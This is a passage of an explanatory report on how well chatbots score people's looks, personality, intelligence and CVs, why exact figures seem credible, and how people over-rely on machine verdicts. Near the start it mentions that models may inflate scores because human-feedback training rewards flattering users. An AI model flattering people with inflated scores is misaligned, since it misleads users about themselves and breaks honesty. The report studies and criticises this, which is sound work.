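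Another possible cause is training on human feedback, since people may prefer answers that flatter them. Safety training could also make low scores less likely, even after a prompt has stopped the models from refusing. Grandas and colleagues didn't test any of these explanations. Flattery alone would not explain why three of the models never gave a 7, so the models may also avoid both ends of the scale.

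The models' ratings vary less from face to face than human ratings do, but the gap is smaller than the raw standard deviations suggest: 1.57 for the human ratings and 0.66 to 0.87 for the models. The human figure includes disagreement among thousands of raters. An ICC of 0.27 implies that differences between faces account for about 27% of the variance, so the human standard deviation across faces is roughly 1.57 × √0.27, or 0.8. If the models' figures describe single runs, removing the noise in the same way leaves about 0.5 to 0.7.

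Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not fully correct the inflation, because the size of the error depends on the face. With other characteristics held constant, people rated men 0.65 points lower than women, while the models rated them only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower. The models therefore inflated men's scores by about half a point more than women's. Relative to White faces, the models also rated Black faces about 0.3 to 0.4 points more favourably than people did, although the set contains only about 13 Black faces.

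Even a perfect correction for level would leave a large error. With a standard deviation of 0.8 across faces and a correlation of 0.75, the error in predicting a panel's average has a standard deviation of 0.8 × √(1 − 0.75²), or about 0.53. The 95% margin is therefore about one point either way on the seven-point scale.

Rated examples can supply part of the missing scale, but a user who just types "rate me out of 10" gives the model none. Xiao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Can ChatGPT rate body-related images like humans?*, asked ChatGPT models to rate 80 images of bodies for how pleasant and how emotionally arousing they were. Including up to five rated examples in the prompt improved agreement with human ratings, especially for GPT-5, but the gains were inconsistent and the models still showed different biases for male and female bodies.

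### Looks change the scores for other traits

People tend to assume that attractive people have other good qualities, which psychologists call the attractiveness halo effect. Models trained on people's descriptions of faces can learn the same association. If a chatbot gives a user high scores for attractiveness, confidence and trustworthiness, all three scores may reflect a single judgment.

In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D’Incà and colleagues (2025) tested this with photographs of 462 people, each with and without a beauty filter. Human raters had found 96.1% of the people more attractive with the filter and nobody less attractive. The researchers asked seven open models 91 questions about each photo, each with two possible answers, such as "confident" or "insecure". They varied the order of the answers and repeated each question, for about 7 million prompts in total.

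On average, the filter changed a model's answers by more than chance would explain on 83.8% of the questions, according to the results section (86.2% in the abstract). Among the 33 questions that offered a good trait and a bad one, the figure was 92.6%, and nearly all of these changes favoured the filtered photo. These percentages measure how widespread the effect is, not its size. Attractiveness might not explain the whole effect, because a filter may also make someone look younger or healthier. But a filter doesn't change anyone's character, so any change it causes in a trustworthiness score is an error.

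Kramer also reported a halo effect in ChatGPT, but one of the figures is weaker evidence than it looks. Dolan writes that in 92.5% of comparisons, ChatGPT chose the more attractive face for at least one of three traits (intelligence, sociability and confidence). Choosing at random for each trait separately would produce this result 87.5% of the time, or 1 − (1/2)³.

Commercial models also infer character from faces more directly. In 13 experiments with four models, Lehr, Lothe and Banaji found that GPT-4o reliably judged people's competence and trustworthiness from their faces. It made similar judgments of primates' faces, which is hard to explain if the scores measure human honesty.

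### Personality scores from writing

Personality is the best case for a chatbot's score of a person, because what people write or say can contain evidence of it and researchers can compare the score with an established questionnaire. Most studies use the Big Five traits, which are openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards negative emotions). Participants answer the questionnaire and write or talk freely. A model then scores their words, and the researchers measure how well its scores correlate with those from the questionnaire.

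In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's personalities from their spontaneous thoughts and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with self-reports at least as well as established benchmarks, such as the agreement between people's own ratings and those of others who know them. The average of the models' scores did best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes.

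The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell*, an article about the same research, says that AI may understand someone better than close friends and family do. It later acknowledges that the study, which included more than 160 people, did not compare the models' judgments with those of friends or family. *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study that did make a similar comparison, in which Derner and colleagues (2024) collected four short texts from each of 155 Czech participants. The participants' partners and outside raters both predicted personality better than GPT-4, which often rated traits as "high" and rarely as "low".

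In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (Matšenas, Lello and colleagues, 2026), 33 people had 20 brief chats with Gemini 2.5 Flash, on subjects such as where they would like to travel or how they had handled a recent mistake. A separate model then scored each trait from the transcripts on a scale of 0 to 120, which the researchers converted to 0 to 100. The scores' correlations with a 50-item questionnaire ranged from 0.38 for agreeableness to 0.58 for extraversion. With so few people, the 95% interval for agreeableness runs from about 0.04 to 0.64. Average scores for both traits also differed significantly between the two methods. The paper calls the other three traits "statistically equivalent", but not finding a difference among 33 people doesn't show that there is none.

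The strongest negative result comes from Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-5 mini, a small model from August 2025, interview transcripts from 518 people, averaging nearly 3,000 words each. The highest correlation between the model's scores and people's self-reports was 0.158, for conscientiousness, and several correlations were slightly negative. On a scale from 1 to 5, the model's scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on average. Ignoring the interviews and giving everyone the group's average self-reported score would have produced an average error no larger than the standard deviation of the self-reports, which was 1.30 for conscientiousness and 1.13 for agreeableness.

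The questionnaire had only ten items, which made the self-reports noisy, but this explains little of the failure. The reliability for conscientiousness was 0.693, so even a perfect measure of the trait could have had a correlation with the self-reports of at most about √0.693, or 0.83. Correcting for this noise would raise the observed correlation from 0.158 to only 0.19.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may partly explain why their results differ from those of Wright and colleagues. Zhu's participants answered set questions about stressful events, while Wright's spoke more freely. The model's role also seems to matter. Di Cursi and colleagues describe a study by Peters and colleagues (2024) in which GPT-4's scores correlated with self-reports at about 0.44 to 0.45 when the chatbot's role was to assess the user's personality. The correlations were lowest when it acted as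 an ordinary assistant, which is probably how most people use chatbots before asking one to describe their personality.

Training with questionnaire scores helped considerably. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini on part of their data, its correlations on the remaining people reached 0.63 for agreeableness and 0.72 for conscientiousness, although the correlation for openness stayed slightly negative. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* also found that models without training for the task performed worst. Chatbots that people ask for a personality profile usually have no such training.

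More detailed instructions do not necessarily make chatbots' judgments reliable. Di Cursi and colleagues gave five models descriptions of each trait and asked whether a text expressed it. The descriptions reduced invalid answers but made the models more likely to say that a trait was present. The researchers set the temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible, yet no combination of model and prompt gave consistently reliable predictions.

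Even a correlation of 0.45, near the middle of the range Matšenas and colleagues found, supports only a rough score. Suppose a questionnaire has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. For a person about whom nothing is known, a guess of 50 has a 95% margin of 19.6 points. Knowing the model's score reduces that margin to 1.96 × 10 × √(1 − 0.45²), or about 17.5 points. A conscientiousness score of 73 is therefore far more precise than the evidence allows. As Zhu and colleagues point out, such a score also predicts how people describe themselves rather than measuring personality directly.

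### Intelligence, CVs and essays

Evidence about intelligence is thinner. Li's dissertation, *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance on the Validity* (2026), used transcripts from 133 people who had talked with a chatbot about their vocational interests. Language models scored the transcripts for personality, intellect and emotional intelligence. For personality and intellect, the scores agreed with self-reports about as well as scores from chats designed to assess those traits did. So a conversation about careers can reveal something about how people see their own intellect, but people who describe themselves as intellectual may not do well on an IQ test.

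To validate a chatbot's IQ estimates, researchers would need to compare them with the same people's scores on a proper IQ test. Suppose the correlation were 0.45, as in the personality example. IQ scores have a standard deviation of 15, so the 95% margin would be about 26 points either way. A user told "your IQ is 118" could plausibly score anywhere from 92 to 144 on the proper test, so he could not tell from the estimate whether he was above average.

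CVs and essays contain evidence that can be relevant to the score, such as a candidate's experience or the quality of an argument. A user can check how repeatable the score is by submitting the same document in several separate chats. If a CV gets 72, 81 and 76 out of 100, the standard deviation is about 4.5, and a gap of two or three points between candidates means little. Consistent scores would not show that the model can identify good employees. To test that, an employer would have to compare the scores with later job performance, ideally including people the model scored low.

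Models may also avoid the lower end of the scale. Grandas and colleagues cite a study by Thelwall (2024) in which models rated the quality of research papers and never gave one the lowest score. If a model scores essays the same way, a student may be reassured by a middling mark that is among the lowest the model gives. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* that language models cannot yet replace validated psychological tests when the stakes are high, which would include many hiring decisions.

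### What each kind of score can bear

A correlation can be converted into the chance that a model puts two randomly chosen people in the right order. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve and r is the correlation between them,

chance of the right order = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

with the arcsine in radians. A correlation of 0 gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. In the table, the "right" order is the one given by the human average for faces and by self-reports for personality. The percentages are approximate, especially for faces, where the correlations are between ranks.

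| Score | Correlation | Right order for two people | Can the number be taken at face value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractiveness, from Claude, GPT or Gemini, averaged over several runs | 0.74–0.76 | about 77% | No, it is about 1.4 to 1.7 points above human ratings on a seven-point scale |
| Attractiveness, from Grok, averaged over 41 runs | 0.58 | 70% | No, it is about 2.2 points above human ratings |
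| Personality, from guided chats (Matšenas and colleagues) | 0.38–0.58 | 62–70% | No, average levels differ for two of the five traits |
| Personality, from interviews scored by GPT-5 mini (Zhu and colleagues) | −0.09 to 0.16 | 47–55% | No, for two traits it is worse than giving everyone the average |

Attractiveness scores and some personality scores can therefore support a rough ranking, but none of the scores in the table can be taken as an absolute value. The evidence doesn't support even a rough ranking for honesty read from a face or IQ guessed from a chat. A CV or essay score might support a ranking if someone has tested the model's scores for similar documents against a relevant outcome.

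Most individual users can't use a ranking, because it requires several people's scores from the same model, with the same prompt and similar photographs or texts. Someone who uploads one selfie and gets a 7.8 has only the absolute value, which is the least supported part of the score.

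## Why do exact numbers seem more credible than round ones?

A user may find a chatbot's "7.8" more convincing than "about 8", even though the evidence supports it no better. People tend to round numbers they are unsure of, so listeners have reason to treat an exact figure as a sign of knowledge. In many experiments on prices, products and general knowledge, people trusted exact numbers more than round ones or were more influenced by them. There is less evidence about scores people receive about themselves, and it does not clearly show that they believe exact scores more.

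### What an exact figure tells a listener

Suppose a visitor asks two passers-by how far it is to the station. One answers "about half a kilometre" and the other "540 metres". The visitor will probably assume the second has measured the distance or looked it up. The philosopher Paul Grice explained such inferences by the norms of cooperative conversation. *The too-much precision effect* (Loschelder, Friese and colleagues, 2016) summarises his idea that people expect a speaker to give as much valid information as the listener needs, and no more.

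A visitor who is told a distance assumes that the speaker is cooperative and only makes claims she has grounds for. Saying "540 metres" takes better grounds than saying "about half a kilometre", because more possible distances would prove it wrong. So when the speaker says "540 metres", the visitor infers that she probably has those grounds and that the figure is probably right.

*Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence* (Welsh, Navarro and Begg, 2011) illustrates why an exact answer is riskier with two estimates of the height of Mount Everest, which it gives as 8,844.43 metres. "8,925 metres" is off by about 81 metres and "9 km" by about 156. But by the usual convention for rounded figures, only "9 km" is right, because it covers everything from 8.5 to 9.5 km, while "8,925 metres" covers a single metre.

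How credible an exact number seems depends on what listeners think of the speaker. *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2012) found in four studies that people had more confidence in the accuracy of estimates stated in finer units, such as days instead of years. The effect disappeared when people doubted that the speaker was following the norms of cooperative conversation.

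Bayes' rule shows how far an exact figure should change a listener's mind. With invented numbers, suppose that half of 100 speakers know the answer. Informed speakers give an exact figure 60% of the time and uninformed speakers 20% of the time. Then 30 informed and 10 uninformed speakers give exact figures, so a speaker who does so has a 30 in 40, or 75%, chance of being informed. In general,

odds after = odds before × (chance of an exact figure if informed / chance of an exact figure if uninformed)

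The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio, here 0.6 / 0.2 = 3, which turns even odds into odds of 3 to 1. A round answer is also evidence. Only 20 of the 60 speakers who round know the answer, so a listener's confidence that such a speaker knows it should fall from 50% to 33%.

The table compares this speaker with a person who often bluffs and with an app that always shows a decimal place. For the app, "informed" means that the score is based on a valid measurement.

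| Source of the number | Exact when informed | Exact when uninformed | Likelihood ratio | Belief after an exact figure, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who usually rounds when unsure | 60% | 20% | 3 | 75% |
| Person who often bluffs | 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 55% |
| App that always shows a decimal | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% |

A user who treats the app like the first speaker will end up at 75% when he should have stayed at 50%. If careful developers rounded their scores and careless ones did not, the ratio could even fall below 1, and an exact figure would be a reason to trust the score less.

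### Do exact answers tend to be right?

Welsh and colleagues tested whether people's more precise estimates are also more accurate. Their 40 participants read 40 facts with four-digit answers, none ending in zero. After a short break, they answered questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. The researchers counted the zeros at the end of each answer and treated answers with fewer zeros as more precise.

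Just over half of the 800 answers ended in zero, although no correct answer did. For each participant, the researchers then calculated how precision, accuracy and confidence were correlated across the 20 answers. People tended to be more exact when they felt surer, with an average correlation of 0.42 between precision and confidence. Precision was a weak cue to accuracy, with an average correlation of only 0.22. By the conversion used earlier for chatbots' rankings, if someone gives two answers, the more exact one would be the more accurate roughly 57% of the time.

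Precision may be a stronger cue to accuracy in other settings. In a pilot study, 36 students answered harder questions without studying the facts first, and the correlation between precision and accuracy was 0.51. Precision also predicted accuracy beyond what confidence ratings could explain. In the main study, the average correlation was still 0.18 after the researchers controlled for confidence, among people who varied their precision.

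The seven participants who never rounded had an average error of 23.3%, compared with 12.6% for everyone else, and were slightly less confident. Seven people are too few for a firm comparison, but this fits what Welsh and colleagues call "random number entry", in which people fill in final digits they don't know. In the pilot, some people typed runs of neighbouring keys, such as 123.

The correlations compare each person's exact answers with the same person's round ones, so a listener can learn little from a speaker's precision without hearing that speaker give both kinds of answer. Like the seven participants who never rounded, an app that always shows one decimal place offers no such contrast.

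### Choosing whom to believe

Welsh and colleagues studied the people giving the numbers and did not settle whether listeners interpret them correctly. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes two experiments on listeners by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014). In one, volunteers rated people who answered geography questions with figures such as "20.85 miles" as more confident than people who gave figures such as "21 miles".

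The other experiment tested whether people choose advisers who give exact numbers. According to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*, 163 paid participants played a game modelled on the television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what products cost. Participants saw suggestions from audience members, some round ($60) and some exact ($63). When choosing who would advise them in later rounds, they preferred the people who had given exact figures.

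This is good evidence that exactness makes an adviser more appealing when people have little other information, but it doesn't show that the players chose well. If exactness is as weak a sign of accuracy in price guesses as it was in the main experiment by Welsh and colleagues, the players gained little by relying on it.

Speed seems to work similarly. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) studied pairs of people who had to agree on answers. The person with strong evidence spoke first on almost three times as many trials as the person with weak evidence, so speaking first had a likelihood ratio of nearly 3, about the same as in the invented example. But whoever spoke first also tended to persuade the other even when the first speaker's evidence was weak. Persuasion worked much the same through a computer as face to face, which suggests that people can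 pick up confidence from text alone. A chatbot usually answers at once whatever the question, so its speed is no better a guide to its knowledge than its decimals are.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) examined a separate question, whether numbers are more credible than words. In the first experiment, 258 people imagined that a financial adviser had said a stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially, or that it had "about a 20% chance" or "about a 70% chance" of doing so. Participants then learned what the stock had done and rated the adviser. A second experiment with 601 people used 25% and 75% instead.

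Numbers had no overall advantage over words in either experiment. They made the adviser more credible only when a low-probability forecast proved wrong, by 0.96 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.80 in the second. When a low-probability forecast proved right, the adviser who had used words was more credible, by 0.80 and 0.46 standard deviations. After high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. Collins and Mandel explain that "unlikely" sounds like advice not to buy, so the adviser gets more of the credit or blame than with "a 20% chance", which leaves the advice unclear.

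These results qualify earlier work by Jenkins and colleagues, which tested only forecasts that turned out wrong. Collins and Mandel reproduced its main finding under those conditions, but the advantage of numbers reversed or vanished under others. They also report that Jenkins and colleagues found no significant difference between the formats before people learned the outcome. That comparison is closer to the situation of someone who uploads a selfie, who usually never learns whether the score was right. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that "7 out of 10" is more credible than "fairly attractive" just because it is a number, and they don't test whether 7.3 is more credible than 7.

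People who use a number instead of a word can at least know that they are discussing the same claim. When Collins and Mandel asked participants to translate "unlikely" into a percentage, the average answer was 48%, far above the 25% the researchers had paired with it.

### When the number comes from software

If people weighed exactness by the likelihood ratio, they would ignore it in a number that no speaker had chosen. *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013) found that people did ignore it in that case. When a price came from a person, an exact figure such as $29.75 pulled people's later estimates towards itself more strongly than a round one such as $30, but exactness had no influence when the price was presented as the result of an automated procedure.

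Kim, Giroux and Lee (2021), in *When do you trust AI?*, reached a different conclusion about AI recommendations for consumers. In five studies, people gave better evaluations and were more willing to act when the AI presented information in an exact format rather than an inexact one. In three of the studies, a statistical analysis indicated that trust explained the effect, since the exact format was associated with more trust, which was associated with better evaluations. This analysis is weaker evidence than the experimental comparison, because something else, such as a general liking for the recommendation, could raise both trust and evaluations.

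Kim and colleagues also found that the effect depended on how accurate the AI's information was and on the objective quality of the recommended products, so what else people could learn affected whether exact numbers worked. Shoppers can often read reviews or try a product, but someone given a score for "femininity" has no comparable way to check it.

Zhang and Schwarz measured estimates, while Kim and colleagues measured evaluations and intentions. The two sets of studies also differ in how the machine appeared to people. A system that recommends products acts somewhat like an adviser, so people may apply the same norms to it as to a human speaker. A chatbot that replies "I'd give you a 7.8" resembles a speaker even more closely. If this explanation is right, people may be less likely to dismiss decimals from a chatbot than from a plain calculation. An experiment could test this by giving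 people the same exact and round figures from each source.

Exact numbers might also seem more credible to people who see the machine as a measuring instrument. The review *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* notes that numbers suggest measurement and calculation. A kitchen scale that shows single grams is usually more precise than one that shows steps of 10 grams, so people have some reason to associate extra digits with better equipment. Scale makers normally choose the number of digits to suit the sensor, but developers of face-scoring apps have no sensor to guide that choice.

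Experience with a tool may affect trust more than the format of its estimates does. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers using an AI decision aid. The researchers expected finer-grained estimates to increase trust and reliance, but the effects of the different formats were not uniform. Drivers relied on the tool more when they perceived its estimates as accurate, averaging 0.63 on the study's measure of reliance, compared with 0.41 when they did not. People who use a tool at work can compare its estimates with what happens, so they may depend less on the number of digits to judge its accuracy.

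People can also follow exact advice because it is easier to carry out, even if they don't find it more credible. In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri gave participants advice about when and how much to charge an electric vehicle on a simulated trip. While the advice was available, specific numerical instructions improved results more than general strategies did, which the researchers attribute mainly to greater compliance. "Precise" here means that the advice named an action to take. An app that tells a boy exactly how many kilograms to lose may likewise get more compliance than one that suggests getting fitter, even if he believes both equally.

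### When exactness backfires

Loschelder and colleagues tested whether a number can be too exact. They ran five experiments, with 1,320 people in total, on anchoring, the tendency of people to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. In one experiment, 230 people without professional negotiating experience and 223 estate agents read a detailed listing for a house. The asking price was always close to €980,000, but the number of exact digits ranged from two (€980,000) to eight (€981,218.37). Participants then stated the most they would pay.

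Among the amateurs, each extra digit raised that maximum by about €29,500, according to the best-fitting line. The agents' answers fitted a curve, in which the maximum rose from about €641,000 at two digits to €724,000 at five, then fell to €616,000 at eight. Prices for jewellery and cars produced similar patterns.

The researchers compared two explanations. An exact price might make people think in finer steps, so that they adjust by €50 at a time instead of €500 and stay closer to the starting figure. Or it might change their opinion of the seller. Ratings of the seller's competence accounted for the results in all five experiments, while how finely people set their counteroffers did not. Moderately exact prices made sellers look well informed, but extremely exact ones made them look incompetent to the experts.

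A request that is too exact can be less effective, but explaining how the figure was calculated could offset this. In the last experiment, 171 recruitment professionals considered a job candidate's salary request. On average, they would pay up to €41,700 when the candidate asked for €48,000 and €43,393 when the request was moderately exact, such as €47,850. When it was exact to the cent, such as €47,842.87, they would pay only €42,016. This rose to €43,325 if the candidate explained that he had averaged salaries in the field and adjusted for his final grade, other qualifications and internships. The explanation's effect on the most exact request narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.063), but the same effect was clearly significant in another experiment with car salespeople.

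Face-scoring apps often provide something similar, such as Umax's separate scores for parts of the face. Such a breakdown could make an exact overall score seem justified even to a sceptical user, although no participant in these experiments saw one.

Users of such apps are also unlikely to react as the estate agents did. The agents knew from years of work that sellers rarely start with a price in cents, whereas app users may see decimals in every score they get. A face-scoring app also falls short of both conditions that Loschelder and colleagues think the backlash probably requires: a human counterpart whose competence people can judge, and a market where round numbers are more common than exact ones.

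Their paper also reports that all 49 studies published on the question by March 2016 found that more exact numbers were stronger anchors. Even if the effect is real and each study had a 95% chance of detecting it, all 49 would do so only about 8% of the time (0.95⁴⁹). At 80%, a common target when researchers plan sample sizes, the chance would be about 1 in 56,000. This suggests that some studies with null results went unpublished, and that the true effect may be smaller or less dependable than the published results imply. In Loschelder and colleagues' data, the correlation between a number's exactness and its influence on amateurs was 0.21, which accounts for about 4% of the variation in their answers.

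Some people distrust high confidence. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, Palmeira and Heath (2025) used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems whose intuitive answers are usually wrong. Low scorers took high confidence as a sign of expertise. High scorers tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and saw moderately confident advisers as more expert, unless the situation suggested that high certainty was justified.

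A reflective user might therefore be suspicious of an app that scores honesty to a tenth of a point, but only if he realises how uncertain such a judgment must be. If he thinks software can measure honesty from a face, he has no reason to find the decimal excessive. Palmeira and Heath varied how confident advisers said they were, so it is also unclear whether decimals alone would provoke the same suspicion.

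They also found that advisers seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to another. This fits the evidence from Welsh and colleagues that precision is informative when a speaker varies it. An app that showed 6.3 for one trait and "can't tell" for another would give users some information about how certain it was of each judgment.

### Exact scores of oneself

The experiments described so far mostly concern prices, products and facts, where a speaker could know the right answer. In *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011) studied a case closer to a machine's judgment of a person. They asked 3,422 US adults to imagine using an online calculator to estimate their lifetime risk of kidney cancer. After answering questions about real risk factors, each participant got a randomly assigned result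 near 2%, shown with zero to three decimal places.

Whole numbers were slightly more believable, with an average rating of 4.35 on a six-point scale, compared with 4.19 for results with three decimals. The share of participants who found the result highly believable was 52% for whole numbers and 42% to 45% for the others. The researchers suggest that whole numbers may be easier to understand. *The Power and Peril of Precise vs. Round Health Message Interventions* similarly cites research showing that people process round numbers more easily and like them better as a result.

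Participants then saw a second estimate with a different number of decimals. Most considered the two equally believable, accurate and scientific. But 20% thought the one with more decimals was more scientific, compared with 11% who chose the one with fewer. When judging believability, 9% chose the one with more decimals and 11% the one with fewer. Extra digits can evidently make a number seem more scientific to some people without making it more believable.

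This is the strongest evidence here against assuming that 6.3 will always convince a user more than 6. But the effect was small, the scenario was hypothetical and every result was close to 2%. A cancer risk is also a probability, which many people find hard to apply to themselves, while a score out of 10 looks like a school mark.

Performance scores are closer to that format. In *Numerical Feedback Roundness Affects the Choice of the Self vs. Others*, Shoham and Munichor (2021) gave people invented scores for word, trivia and geography tasks, some round (such as 60 or 80) and others exact (such as 61 or 83). In the two studies where participants rated their own performance, ratings were slightly higher after exact scores. Neither difference was significant, though a small effect remains possible. The researchers did not ask participants whether they believed the scores.

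None of these experiments used scores for looks or personality, so it is only a hypothesis that their findings on products and general knowledge apply to such scores. If they do, a decimal place can strengthen a user's existing belief that an app measures something, but it should do little to convince someone who is sure that it doesn't. For example, if a user thinks there is a 1% chance that an app can measure honesty from a photo, mistakenly giving the decimal place a likelihood ratio of 3 raises his estimate only to about 3%. If he starts at 50%, the same mistake raises it to 75%.

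An exact score may still lead users to compare themselves with others. In the trivia study, Shoham and Munichor let participants choose between seeing their own previous score and seeing other people's average. About 52% of those with an exact score chose other people's average, compared with 33% of those with a round one. In the geography study, the figures were about 59% and 38%. A fifteen-year-old who gets 6.3 instead of 6 may be more inclined to ask what his friends got, even if he is no surer that the app is right.

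## Do people rely more on a verdict because a machine gave it?

People often give a number more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than from other ordinary people. The difference is usually moderate, and it can disappear or reverse when the alternative is an expert or their own judgment, or after they have seen the algorithm make mistakes. People are also bad at noticing that an adviser is unreliable unless they see the right answers, which rarely happens when the adviser is scoring people.

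### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a wrong output (a commission error), such as by rejecting a good applicant because software gave her a low score. It can also lead them to miss something the machine failed to flag (an omission error), such as a false qualification in a CV.

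In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared students with and without a computer aid in a simulated cockpit. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), students with the aid made errors on 65% of its false prompts, even though their instruments contradicted the prompts. They also missed 41% of the events that the aid failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of the same events.

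*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, gives a fuller account of what appears to be the same study. The 80 students steered a symbol with a joystick while watching a map and gauges. Half also had the aid, which announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but the map and gauges were always accurate.

On average, the students estimated that 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%. Although they underestimated its accuracy, they still followed about two-thirds of its wrong instructions.

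The aid still improved their performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got 94% right when the aid worked and 47% right on the 12 events where it was wrong or silent. If those two rates stayed the same, the aid would lower overall performance once it failed on more than about 23% of events. An app that scores honesty from a face gives no correct prompts to offset the errors it causes.

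Skitka gave Aviation Today several explanations: people like to save effort, they work less hard when they share a task, and they may treat a computer as an authority that is smarter than they are. In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. A recruiter with 200 applications to read by Friday is in that position.

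Experience doesn't necessarily prevent these errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. The same pilots said in a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

### How far advice moves an estimate

Researchers usually measure reliance on numerical advice in two steps. A participant makes an estimate, sees the advice and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

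weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a recruiter gives a candidate 60 out of 100, sees a machine score of 82.4 and settles on 75. The weight she gave the machine's score is (75 − 60) / (82.4 − 60), or about 0.67. It would be 0 if she had ignored the score and 1 if she had adopted it.

Whether 0.67 is too much depends on how accurate she and the machine are. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate final answer comes from

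best weight = R / (R + M)

where R is the variance of the recruiter's errors and M is the variance of the machine's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. A weight of 0.67 is right if the machine's error variance is half the recruiter's. If the score carries no information about the candidate, the best weight is 0.

People usually give other people's advice too little weight. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report that people typically move their estimates only 30% to 35% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway towards a randomly chosen person's estimate would generally be more accurate.

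A recruiter who moved her rating 0.67 of the way toward a machine's score of 82.4 might have moved it just as far if a colleague had given the score. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers give everyone the same number and change only whether it is labeled as coming from a machine or a person.

### When the machine label adds weight

Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photo, then gave all of them the same advice, 163 pounds. They told some participants that this was the average estimate from a past experiment, and others that an algorithm had calculated it from past participants' estimates. On average, the first group moved 30% of the way from their first guess to the advice, and the second group moved 45% (a "weight of advice" of 0.30 and 0.45). At these averages, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 149 in the first group and 152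 in the second.

Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm only averaged the estimates. Calling the average an algorithm made people rely on it more. Face-scoring apps may benefit from the same effect when they present a prediction of a panel's average rating as an AI's verdict.

The person weighed 164 pounds, so participants would have done better to adopt the advice almost completely. Their extra reliance on the algorithm was therefore not overtrust. An experiment that compares reliance on two sources can find more reliance on the algorithm without showing that people relied on it too much.

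Logg and colleagues call the effect algorithm appreciation. They also found it in an experiment closer to face scoring, in which 286 people predicted how someone named Mike or Julia would judge a potential romantic partner, including the partner's attractiveness. The team asked researchers to guess the outcome of this experiment, and they predicted that people would prefer human advice.

An algorithm label can have a stronger effect when the task is hard. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* (Bogert, Schecter and Watson, 2021) reports three experiments in which about 1,500 people in total were asked to count the people in photographs of crowds. They received advice labeled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11, and by almost 0.04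 more on hard photos. In the second, the label's overall advantage came entirely from the hard photos.

Estimating someone's character from a selfie is also hard, so users might give a machine's answer extra weight. But difficulty is a good reason to rely on a machine only if it can do the task. Unlike character, a large crowd can be counted, so a machine trained to count has a plausible advantage over a person glancing at the same photo. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found either no effect of difficulty or less reliance on algorithms when tasks were harder.

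In their first experiment, participants who received algorithmic advice spent less time on each photo and were more confident in their own first guesses over the whole session than those who received the crowd's advice. The groups had not differed on the first photo, before anyone had seen advice. A machine adviser may therefore affect how carefully people look at the photos as well as how far they revise their guesses after seeing the advice.

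### Experts are a harder comparison

*Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found no significant effect of labeling advice as a machine's. In the study, 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice exam questions on 25 subjects. All the advice came from a GPT model, but Zhang told some students it came from an "AI chatbot" and others it came from an "expert". Students reported how likely they thought each answer was to be correct before and after seeing the advice. The weight of advice measured how much of their initial doubt about the suggested answer disappeared.

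This result is compatible with algorithm appreciation, because Zhang compared the machine with an expert, while Logg and Bogert compared it with ordinary people. People could rate a chatbot as highly as an expert and still rate it above their peers. The result is also imprecise. Without written justifications, the expert's weight was 0.027 lower than the chatbot's, with a standard error of 0.059. The 95% interval runs from about 0.14 lower to 0.09 higher, so it includes an advantage for the chatbot nearly as large as the one Logg and colleagues found for an algorithm.

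Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, compared how much people relied on advice from ChatGPT, their peers and linguistic experts. Participants estimated how much of a news article a person had written and how much an AI had. They relied more on both ChatGPT and the experts than on their peers. They relied more on ChatGPT than on the experts in the main experiment, but more on the experts in a later one.

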